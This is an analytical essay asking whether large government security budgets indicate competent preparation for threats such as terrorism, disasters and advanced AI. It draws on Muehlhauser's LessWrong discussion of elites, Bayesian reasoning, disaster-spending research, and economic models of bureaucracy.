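# Does heavy government spending on security produce competent preparation?

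## The argument that security spending does not ensure competence

Sceptics argue that a large security budget is a sign that a government is worried, and that a worried government can still prepare badly. States spend very large sums on protection against war, terrorism, epidemics and other serious threats. The Washington Post reporters Dana Priest and William Arkin noted in *A hidden world, growing beyond control* (2010) that the publicly announced US intelligence budget was $75 billion in 2009, two and a half times its size on the day before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some people infer from spending on this scale that states will prepare competently for any danger they come to take seriously, including advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people across most important tasks, and the frontier systems leading towards them.

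A complaint from inside the American system illustrates the sceptics' argument. In 2007 Major General John Custer was director of intelligence at US Central Command, the military headquarters running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He visited the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, which Washington had set up to combine its agencies' knowledge of terrorism, and told him that in four and a half years the Center had "never produced one shred of information that helped me prosecute three wars". Custer recalled the visit two years later, and Priest and Arkin printed the remark in July 2010 and again in their 2011 book *Top Secret America*.

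Custer's complaint needs some discounting because his four and a half years include the start-up period, before the Center existed under that name. Its predecessor, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, opened on 1 May 2003 with about three dozen people on loan from other parts of the government, according to an NCTC primer. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence dates the merger into the present Center to August 2004. Custer was also speaking as one customer among several, and the Center's director replied that it existed to serve policymakers in Washington rather than commanders in the field.

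The passage reached the debate about AI through Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. By early June 2013 he had posted a question on the forum LessWrong: *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He used "elites" to mean the world's most powerful decision-makers. From that September he listened to many audiobooks and copied extracts that seemed relevant into the comments under his post. These included the Custer passage and extracts from books on nuclear accidents, high-frequency trading and the decline of violence.

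These were only reading notes. Muehlhauser wrote that he was doing the "collection" stage of an earlier project without the "analysis" stage. That project was apparently MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), a study of historical analogies. To choose books, he started by browsing the two thousand best-selling non-fiction audiobooks on one site, and mostly picked titles that promised case studies of policy-making, power and technology. Books chosen this way probably cover more official blunders than quiet successes. One reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed to another gap by asking whether the security bureaucracy was any better in other countries, and later clarified, when asked, that "better" meant more efficient.

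### The argument for hope

The worked-out reasoning is in the post itself. Muehlhauser set down what he called an argument for hope, so that readers could attack it. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, adding that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details, and said that he did not endorse it himself. In outline it runs:

1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
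2. Visible signals will probably precede it.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons for the opening premise. Elites took effective measures against asteroids, and they devote large resources to climate change. An AI disaster would hurt the powerful and their own groups, so selfishness favours caution about AI in a way that it may not with the climate. Information also becomes easier to get over time. Unlike the asteroid example, which is evidence of a result, the climate example is evidence of money and effort, the kind that Custer's complaint puts in doubt.

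A reader of Muehlhauser's post rejected the point about selfishness outright, arguing that the incentives are as badly aligned as they are for the climate. A laboratory or country that slows down loses money, pride and perhaps the chance to be first, while everybody suffers if there is a disaster. The economist James Miller had made a similar case about states, which Muehlhauser quoted in a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013). Suppose the American and Chinese militaries can each build superhuman AI slowly and fairly safely, or quickly and dangerously. The United States may be tempted to hurry in either case, to win if China goes slowly or to avoid losing if China hurries. Both could understand the danger and race anyway, so more warning or more money would not help them much.

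The premise about visible signals rested on how AI research usually proceeds. New ideas often take years of small adjustments before they work. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly followed smooth curves. Tests of human-level performance shape what people believe about progress, and Muehlhauser expected such tests to become more frequent as advanced AI approached. He also thought observers could chart a system's capacity to improve its own design, known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this capacity was probably "AI-complete", or about as hard to build as human-level AI. If so, it would be unlikely to appear early and by surprise. If AI succeeded, researchers at the time could probably understand why.

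The step from safety measures to a good outcome has the least support. Leaders could use simple rules of thumb, such as who holds a Nobel prize, to find the best expert opinion. The easiest AI designs to build might be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Early AI systems could help solve safety problems, which would pull development towards systems that are both safe and powerful. Muehlhauser wrote that arms races are not insurmountable. None of these points addresses whether the organisations carrying out the measures would do so competently.

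The readers disagree here about how gradual the problem is. One commenter on the post expected reward and punishment, trade and legal institutions to control AI systems of roughly human ability, which would make the people in charge complacent, and then to stop working on systems well beyond that level. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Elites and AI*, took nearly the opposite view. He expected each hard control problem to follow a slightly easier one with only slightly lower stakes, so that people would get practice, and he expected economic pressure to keep the available solutions from falling too far behind. A mediocre agency might learn on the job if Christiano is right, but on the commenter's view its early success would lead it to trust methods that later fail.

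Muehlhauser conceded that the argument was rough and, as stated, not deductively valid. Part of the trouble is that it relies on several steps that are each only probable, and they are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. The steps are that signals come first, that elites act on them, and that the elites' measures suffice. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A good outcome may be more likely than that, since there may be other routes to one.

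Each of his three doubts concerns one of the three links. He thought that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning, that there was a greater than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI, and that the elites' safety measures would probably be insufficient. The doubt about signals has held up least well. A reader objected at the time that machines already beat people at many tasks, and AI has since advanced in public view, so the case now depends mainly on the other two.

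In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not", but warned that the opinions he had collected were neither a representative sample nor strong evidence. Some were hopeful. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that states had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than ten thousand existed. He also thought that the most powerful people tended to be the most rational, and that even those who cared nothing for the distant future would want to prevent a global catastrophe. Another reader asked which problems governments handle most intelligently, and suggested weather forecasting, disease research and a statistical model that helped New York City choose buildings for fire inspection. That is a better question than whether elites are wise, because the answer might differ between agencies.

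Custer's complaint bears on the doubt about insufficient measures. Washington did not ignore terrorism after the very clear warning of 2001. Congress voted the money, and the government created a body for the purpose. If Custer was right, the problem arose after those steps had been taken.

### What counts as competence

Much of the disagreement about spending comes from people using one word to mean several things. A bureaucracy is a large organisation run by appointed staff under written rules and a budget that others grant. Security spending is public money meant to prevent, detect or respond to serious threats, from terrorism to epidemics, whether or not it achieves anything.

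Preparation is work done before a threat arrives so that a state can prevent or meet it. Capability is what an organisation could do if called on today, rather than what it has spent or planned. Performance is what it achieves when the threat, or a realistic test, arrives. Suppose a health ministry is worried about an epidemic. Its budget for masks is security spending, and buying and storing them is preparation. Its capability is the number of usable masks it could deliver to hospitals this week. If half the masks have deteriorated in the warehouse, its capability is smaller than one would expect from its accounts, and if the lorries then go to the wrong hospitals, its performance is worse still.

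Preparation is competent when it produces the capability the threat calls for, in time. A ministry that could supply every hospital in the country only a year after an epidemic began has not prepared competently, because the capability came too late. When people call a state competent in this setting, they mean that it can be relied on to prepare competently.

People judge security by spending largely because capability and performance are harder to see. An outsider can often find a budget, but capability is frequently secret, and performance may stay unknown until it is needed. Officials can be in much the same position. John Vines, a retired lieutenant general who reviewed how the Defense Department tracked its most sensitive programmes, told Priest and Arkin that the system had no process to coordinate its activities. "We consequently can't effectively assess whether it is making us more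 safe," he said. His remark leaves open the possibility that the programmes were working rather well.

### Three claims about money

Someone who tells a story like Custer's might be making any of these claims:

- Spending does not guarantee competence.
- Spending is weak evidence of competence.
- Spending tends to damage competence.

If even one well-funded agency has failed at its task, then spending does not guarantee competence, and someone who doubts Custer's account can surely supply another case. But hardly anybody believes in such a guarantee, so disproving it adds very little to the debate.

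The claim that heavy spending makes preparation worse is much harder to support. It requires evidence that the same organisation would have done better with less money, and visible waste alone is not enough. Priest and Arkin offer some support, reporting that after 2001 agencies received more money than they could responsibly spend and that lines of responsibility blurred as new organisations multiplied. But an agency can waste half of a budget increase and still become somewhat stronger.

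The claim worth testing is that heavy security spending is weak evidence of competent preparation. This claim matters to people deciding how far to trust a state, because they can see that it spends heavily but can't see how it would have done with a smaller budget. They have to decide how much more confident the spending should make them.

### How weak is weak?

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the claim exact. It needs three numbers, and the ones here are invented purely to show the mechanism. Before looking at any budget, an observer gives a state a 0.3 chance of being competent. The observer thinks that a competent state would spend heavily with probability 0.9, and that an incompetent one would do so with probability 0.6. Then:

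P(competent, given heavy spending) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 30 are competent, and 27 of those spend heavily on security. The other 70 are not competent, and 42 of those also spend heavily. So 27 of the 69 heavy spenders are competent, or about 39%. An observer who learns that a state spends heavily should raise the probability that it is competent from 30% to 39%, but should still think it is more likely to be incompetent.

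The result depends on the ratio between the two spending probabilities, 0.9 to 0.6, not on the size of the budget. If only 10% of incompetent states spent heavily, seeing heavy spending would raise the observer's estimate that a state is competent to 0.79. If competent and incompetent states spent heavily equally often, the estimate would not change. If incompetent states were slightly more likely to spend heavily, perhaps because they keep paying for emergencies they failed to prevent, heavy spending would slightly lower the estimate, even if the money did no damage.

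Low spending is more informative than heavy spending. On the same invented numbers, only 3 of the 30 competent states spend little, against 28 of the 70 incompetent ones, so a state that spends little has a chance of about 0.10 of being competent. That fall from 0.30 is much larger than the rise to 0.39 for a state that spends heavily. A state can hardly prepare for a large threat without money, so sceptics about security budgets are wrong to treat money as irrelevant, as they sometimes do.

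The rule also applies to Custer's complaint. Priest and Arkin conducted hundreds of interviews with current and former officials and contractors. In a system of that size, a reporter would probably find a furious general whether the Center was failing or doing well. One such general, like one large budget, should therefore change an observer's view only slightly.

Whether 0.6 is anywhere near the truth depends on what happens after a government has decided to pay. Between a danger and a good response a state has to get through five steps:

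1. Warning: somebody recognises the danger and gets the message to the people who control the budget.
2. Money: those people pay for preparation, in competition with everything else they could fund.
3. Work on the threat: the money goes into dealing with that danger, and not into whatever the agency was already doing or had long wanted to buy.
4. Coordinated capability: the separate pieces of work fit together into something that the state could use today.
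5. Performance: the capability holds up when the threat or a realistic test arrives.

A large security budget shows that a state has completed the first two steps for some threat, though perhaps not for the one in question. States that fail at the third step or later can have budgets as large as those of states that complete every step. The more often states fail at these later steps, the closer their probability of spending heavily is to that of states that complete every step, and the less an observer can learn from the budget.

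## Why warnings do not always lead to money for preparation

Governments often know about a danger for years without paying to prepare for it. Natural disasters are useful for studying this because they recur and the American government records its spending on them by county. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used those records to find out whether elections give presidents a reason to prepare.

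### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra combined three sets of data for about 3,100 American counties. Election returns gave the vote for the president's party at each presidential election from 1988 to 2004. A Census Bureau record gave federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, which included flood control, earthquake planning and training for firefighters. A University of South Carolina database gave the damage to property and crops. The researchers added up spending and damage over the three years before each election.

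Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness. It spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year over the same period, in 2008 prices.

Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ from other counties in many ways, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections. They also controlled for nationwide changes in each year, such as the state of the economy, and for damage and the county's previous vote. The president's party tended to win more votes in a county when relief spending there was higher. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would gain the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated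 effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the apparent electoral reward for relief spending could arise because presidents send more relief to places that already support their party. A county that gave the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the previous election received about 1.8% more relief. Preparedness spending did not follow votes in this way, so the finding that it won no votes is less open to this objection.

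Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within a single presidential term, so the lack of reward does not seem to be explained by later presidents getting the credit. Nor did voters reward large projects more than small ones. They did reward disaster relief paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that went to whole communities, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward grants for work such as strengthening their own roofs.

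### How much preparedness is worth

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in avoided damage. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% less damage is a saving of about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more spending is $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the extra spending gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within one four-year cycle.

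A levee goes on working after the next election, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that preparedness projects lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years those rates compound to factors of 1.17 and 1.26, and each cycle's saving is worth less than the one before by the product of the two. The whole series adds up to:

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15

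The standard error that Healy and Malhotra published for the 0.105 figure implies a wide range, very roughly $3 to $27 for every dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably achieve less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths and injuries. Even $3 back for every dollar would be a good return, so the case that the United States spent too little does not depend on the $15 figure.

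### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied votes and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but researchers who asked people for their opinions got a rather different answer.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on county records of damage and injuries. Even a dramatic claim about savings had only a modest effect. The researchers told a random third of the sample that more investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those people gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average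 among people who had heard nothing about costs or relief. Price also affected support for a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was almost 5 points higher, out of 100, when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million.

Bechtel and Mannino thought these results helped explain opposition to preparedness, but 48% hardly looks like opposition when, on Healy and Malhotra's figures, preparedness received about 6% of the federal money for the two purposes. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) made much the same point and reported two new surveys. In the first, of 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The second survey, in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds,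 gave similar results.

They also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disasters. Spending more on prevention increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for spending more on relief.

To check how people actually vote, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found twelve, eleven of which legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of those eleven, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters at general elections over a similar period. The sample is so small that one more defeat would have brought the pass rate for preparedness measures below 75%.

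Georgia Tech, where Nicholas Short works, publicised this research in March 2026 in *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*. It stated that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who put prevention first. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the research covered real votes only on ballot measures, and its candidates were hypothetical.

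### Why opinions and votes can differ

The surveys and the election returns are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had spent and on what, which real voters seldom know. Relief reaches people as a cheque, soon after a disaster that has been in the news. A levee that holds does not make the news, and nobody sees the flood it prevented. If, say, only one voter in fifty learned of the spending on preparation, a gain of ten points among those voters would be a gain of a fifth of a point overall.

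Voters in a presidential election also have to weigh disasters alongside the economy, war and every other issue, while voters in a referendum on flood control decide only that issue. People who have just lost a house care far more about relief than most people care about a dam.

Politicians may contribute to the gap. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. They found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, while the legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness. A policy brief on the study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, advises legislators that they could use this support to improve their chances of re-election. That may be true, but if Healy and Malhotra are right about how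 people vote, legislators may have good reason to expect little electoral benefit. Voters who want levees cannot reward the politicians who funded them if they don't know who those politicians are.

Voters may reward preparation more when it is well publicised. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had apparently helped to limit the damage there.

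### How the money comes and goes

A disaster can prompt spending that warnings did not. In January 2005 experts were calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a ticking time bomb. Large-scale action came only in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, when 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control. Supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument. This was the only one of the twelve ballot measures for which Gilens and colleagues found a state-wide poll to compare with the result. Their most direct evidence that people vote as they say they will therefore comes from a time when voters could easily remember a recent flood.

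Such interest does not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The question's wording had changed, which probably exaggerates the fall, but the city's earlier history is similar. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees there. The work's completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

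Funding for epidemics has followed the same pattern. In December 2014, a few months after doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, Congress voted about $5.4 billion in emergency funding for the response in West Africa and preparation at home. In February 2016 the White House asked for about $1.9 billion to deal with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Congress did not approve the money until late September, when it voted $1.1 billion. In the meantime, within sixteen months of the Ebola vote, the administration moved $589 million to Zika from other uses, including $510 million left over from the Ebola funding. Ordinary health budgets continue between outbreaks, so emergency votes exaggerate the swings in total funding. Still, it is hard to maintain laboratories and keep trained staff on money that arrives so irregularly.

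### Why terrorism kept its money

Terrorism is an exception. The federal government was evidently willing to pay for preparation, though mainly against the danger that had just struck. In the three years before the 2004 election, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell to $0.53 per person, from $1.59 in the previous election cycle. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. With grants to fire departments included, most of which were related to terrorism, the total was $3.55 per person.

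The recent shock explains why this spending started better than why it persists. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect* that more people carry insurance against earthquakes after one occurs, and that the number then declines steadily as memories fade. A Cato Institute review of opinion polls found that Americans' expressed concern about terrorism declined little after 2001, although fading memories should have reduced it too.

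Sunstein's main idea, probability neglect, may help here. It is the tendency, when emotions are strong, to think about how bad an outcome would be and not about how likely it is. He gives the example of people who would pay $100 to remove a risk of losing $900, whether that risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If people never thought much about the probability of an attack, several years without one will not reassure them much.

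Officials can reason in the same way. *The one per cent doctrine* (Bertram, 2008) describes Vice-President Dick Cheney's view that policy should treat a 1% chance of a military, security or terrorist catastrophe as a certainty. If an attack that would do $10 billion of damage has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million, and a government that cared only about average losses would spend at most about that much to remove the whole risk. Treating the attack as certain raises the limit to $10 billion. Bertram notes that the American government did not apply this rule to climate change.

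Probability neglect can't be the whole explanation, because Ebola was frightening too. It also matters whether there is an enemy. Sunstein's *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007) added outrage to the list of causes, and it is hard to be outraged at a virus or a river. Terrorists continue to make threats between attacks, which keeps the danger in the news. Protection against them is visible too, and Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as preparedness that the public can easily see, unlike most work on floods.

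In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) doubts that mistakes about risk explain much of this. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers to life, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Respondents ranked terrorism third as a government priority but 51st for the deaths it causes, close to bicycle accidents. They also ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for the government's duty to protect people, behind nuclear war. This suggests that people want protection from terrorism even though they know it kills few Americans.

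Friedman's results are evidence against the idea that people simply get the numbers wrong. They are weaker evidence against Sunstein's account, because some of Sunstein's own examples are people who admit that flying is safe and still refuse to fly. The two disagree about whether setting the numbers aside is an error or a reasonable judgement about what governments are for. Friedman accepts that people may appeal to fairness to justify policies they favour for other reasons, so a survey like his probably cannot settle the disagreement.

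### What attention can buy

Political attention can raise a lot of money quickly, and it works best for things a government can buy once, before interest fades. It helps to have a plan ready, as California did for its levees. Attention is much less reliable for funding maintenance, permanent staff, or preparation for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. It also does not distribute money in proportion to risk. A large counterterrorism budget is therefore weak evidence that the same government will pay to prepare for a danger with no recent victims and no obvious culprit.

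More of the usual warnings may not change this. Friedman observes that efforts to raise awareness of pandemics, climate change and AI all assume that voters would give these problems more priority if they understood how much harm the problems could do. If he is right, campaigners would do better to argue that the victims don't deserve the harm and that preventing it is the government's job. Even then, voters would need a way to find out whether the government had done that job.

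## How agencies can spend more without becoming more capable

Legislators set an agency's budget, but like voters, they know far less than its officials about what the work costs and how well it is going. The budget can therefore grow faster than the agency's capability in several ways.

### Officials who want larger budgets

The best-known account comes from the economist William Niskanen, who published the first version while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau seeks the largest possible budget, because pay, power, reputation and patronage all tend to grow with it. He thought even public-spirited officials do this, because they need money to change anything. He developed the theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*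 (1971).

Niskanen also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, to take or leave, rather than selling its output by the unit as a shop does. His example of a pure bureau of this kind was the Defense Department. The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, describes how officials could exploit this arrangement because the legislature knows how much it values the work but, unlike them, not what the work costs. The officials find the largest programme whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, and exaggerate the cost of anything smaller.

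The mathematics is short. Let Q be the amount of output, such as the number of patrols. Suppose that Q units are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and cost at least cQ + dQ² to produce. Here a is roughly what the first unit is worth and c is roughly what it costs, while b and d set how quickly further units lose value and become dearer. The net benefit is:

(a − c)Q − (b + d)Q²

This is greatest when one more unit would be worth exactly what it costs, or a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ. The best output is therefore:

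Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

A bureau that wants the largest budget keeps growing past that point, until the most the legislature would pay only just covers the cost. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² and dividing by Q gives:

Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is twice the best output. With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the best output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, for a net benefit of 800. The bureau produces 40 units, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. The extra 20 units cost 1,600 but are worth only 800, which cancels the net benefit of the first 20. Contractors and specialised staff may still gain, because a larger bureau can bid up what it pays them. Niskanen expected them to help the bureau campaign for money.

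This version of Niskanen's model predicts that a bureau will produce too much, but not that its work will be bad. Niskanen noted that an analyst looking for waste in such a bureau would find none, because it produces everything as cheaply as it can. If the bureau runs patrols, it runs twice as many as the country should be paying for, and the country is presumably a little safer. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that a well-funded agency is good value for money, but not to doubt that it is capable.

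Waste appears in the model when the work is cheap compared with its value. Suppose each unit costs a flat 20, so that d = 0. The bureau could cover the cost of 80 units, but the legislature sees no value in any unit after the 50th, so the bureau stops there. The legislature would pay up to 2,500 for those 50 units. The bureau could produce them for 1,000, but its officials find ways to spend the other 1,500. If a scare then raises a from 100 to 120, output rises by 20%, to 60 units, while the budget rises by 44%, to 3,600. Niskanen wrote that old bureaus, and those facing a rapid increase in demand, "couldn't care less" about reducing their costs. American intelligence agencies faced such an increase after 2001.

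The Canadian economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger centred their own version on this slack in 1974. In it, officials want the largest gap between the budget and the minimum cost, because they can spend the difference on extra staff, pleasant offices or favourite projects. In the example with d = 1, officials who cared only about the gap would produce the ideal 20 units and charge 1,600 for them, twice the minimum cost. Niskanen later accepted that this version better described what officials want. It is also closer to what sceptics about security spending have in mind, since spending doubles while output stays the same.

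Both versions give the legislature a weak role. John Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of each unit. A committee that can ask for half the programme, or compare the price with another agency's, should get a better deal. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen began his book with passive sponsors and later let them pursue their own interests.

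The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed Niskanen's account of officials' motives. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that senior officials gain little from money that passes straight through their agency to contractors, claimants or other public bodies. He thought they would rather have a small, well-placed staff doing interesting policy work and hand routine jobs to others. If Dunleavy is right, large security budgets owe less to empire-building than Niskanen thought. But preparation could still suffer, because checking stores and maintaining equipment are the sort of routine jobs these officials would want to hand over.

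The evidence on budget-maximising is mixed. André Blais and Stéphane Dion reviewed it in the early 1990s and found good support for the claim that officials ask for larger budgets, but much less for the claims that they get them or that bigger budgets advance their careers. Individual agencies also differ a great deal. In 2014 an intruder ran through much of the White House before an off-duty agent who happened to be nearby caught him. According to Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, the Secret Service initially hinted that it was short of resources. By contrast, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), described a Massachusetts vehicle registry that lost a quarter of its workers in 1981 while its workload was rising. It had outdated equipment and long queues, and it made no effort to take on new functions.

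Managers in large companies also like big budgets, and head offices often can't see what a division's work really costs. But most companies have customers who can go elsewhere. A volume from the US National Academies observes that competition forces firms to adapt or go out of business, whereas government agencies are notoriously hard to close. A defence contractor with one customer and no serious rival faces much less of this competitive pressure.

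Niskanen suggested letting bureaus compete for each other's work, paying senior officials more when they deliver the same output for less, or contracting the work to private firms. He acknowledged that the last two would require better measures of output than governments had. Such measures might be possible for patrols, but readiness is very hard to measure, and measuring only part of it can make matters worse.

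### Work that is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and good writing.

In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and an employer can reward only those it can measure. Usually, the more effort the worker puts into one task, the more burdensome further effort on the others becomes. A reward for measured work then draws out extra effort, but it also draws effort away from everything else. When one task is impossible to measure, the best reward for the other is proportional to:

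M − kU

Here M is the value of an extra unit of measured work, U is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If M is 1, U is 3 and k is 0.5, then M − kU is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so any reward for the measured task does harm. This can happen even when the employer can measure that task perfectly.

Ministers building a stockpile of masks can count the masks that staff buy, but can't easily see whether staff replace old stock and rehearse deliveries. Suppose staff on a fixed salary willingly work 40 hours a week, and the value of the stockpile is the hours spent on buying multiplied by the hours spent on upkeep. If staff divide their time equally, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If ministers then promise promotion to whoever buys the most masks, staff might work 50 hours and spend them all on buying, and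 the value would be 50 × 0 = 0. Most real staff wouldn't abandon upkeep entirely, but they would probably spend less time on it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract when important work is hard to measure. The result depends on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a special reward, which Holmstrom and Milgrom thought was realistic.

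Governments rarely pay officials by results, but they do reward agencies for what legislators can see, including spending. Wilson describes the rush to spend in Washington before 30 September, when the financial year ends and most agencies must return unspent money to the Treasury. An agency that runs out early may ask Congress for more. Officials therefore gain nothing material by saving money, and buying things is the quickest way to use it up. A larger budget could reduce capability if it came with pressure to show quick, countable results, because staff would move from maintenance and training to purchasing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows only that this is possible, and the evidence they cite comes from sales forces and fast-food chains, not security agencies.

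Their examples are mostly commercial, so there is little doubt that companies have the same problem. But companies can let the worker own the asset, a remedy that governments mostly lack. A fast-food franchisee pays the parent firm at most 10% of sales and keeps the long-term value of the business, so he has reason both to sell hard and to look after the place. The salaried managers of company-owned branches typically receive no explicit incentives, because rewarding this month's sales might lead them to neglect the branch.

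Nobody can own a share of a country's readiness the way shareholders own a company's future. But if a disaster costs far more than the company is worth, shareholders lose only what they invested, so ownership gives a company too little reason to prepare for the largest dangers.

Some of the remedies work equally well in government. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A ministry could have one office buy masks and another office, with staff on fixed pay, look after them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treated bureaucracies' rigid rules as a sensible response to poor measurement, since it is often easier to forbid a distraction than to reward the work it displaces. Rigid rules alone are therefore poor evidence that an agency is incompetent.

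Committed staff help most, because they do unmeasured work without a reward. Cameron and de Figueiredo studied how agencies could keep such people. They argue that well-designed personnel policies can separate "slackers" from "zealots" and encourage the zealots to build expertise, but they also find an unavoidable trade-off between expertise and political control.

### Agencies that cannot see their results

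Wilson sorted government agencies into four kinds, based on whether managers can observe what their staff do all day and whether they can observe what difference that work makes.

| Kind of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Armed forces in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | Criminal investigation |
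| Coping | No | No | Schools |

Most preparation for rare events is procedural, in that a manager can inspect the warehouse, read the training records and count the drills, but cannot see whether any of it would work until the danger arrives. Wilson's book classifies the armed services and the American workplace safety regulator as procedural agencies. Managers in such agencies tend to judge people by whether they followed the procedure, because they have no better measure, and they have no regular way of finding out whether the procedure itself is any good.

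Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of arriving in any year. A director who serves four years then has an 81% chance of leaving office before it arrives. Most directors would leave with a clean record whether or not they had prepared well, so their successors would learn little from those records.

Some security work is even harder to manage. An intelligence officer cultivating a source abroad works out of sight, and his superiors may never learn whether the information prevented anything, so this work is closer to coping. Police patrols present a similar difficulty. Wilson (1993) observed in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that attempts to measure police performance almost always measure activity instead, such as arrests or response times. The murder rate is not a reliable measure of performance either, because it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the police.

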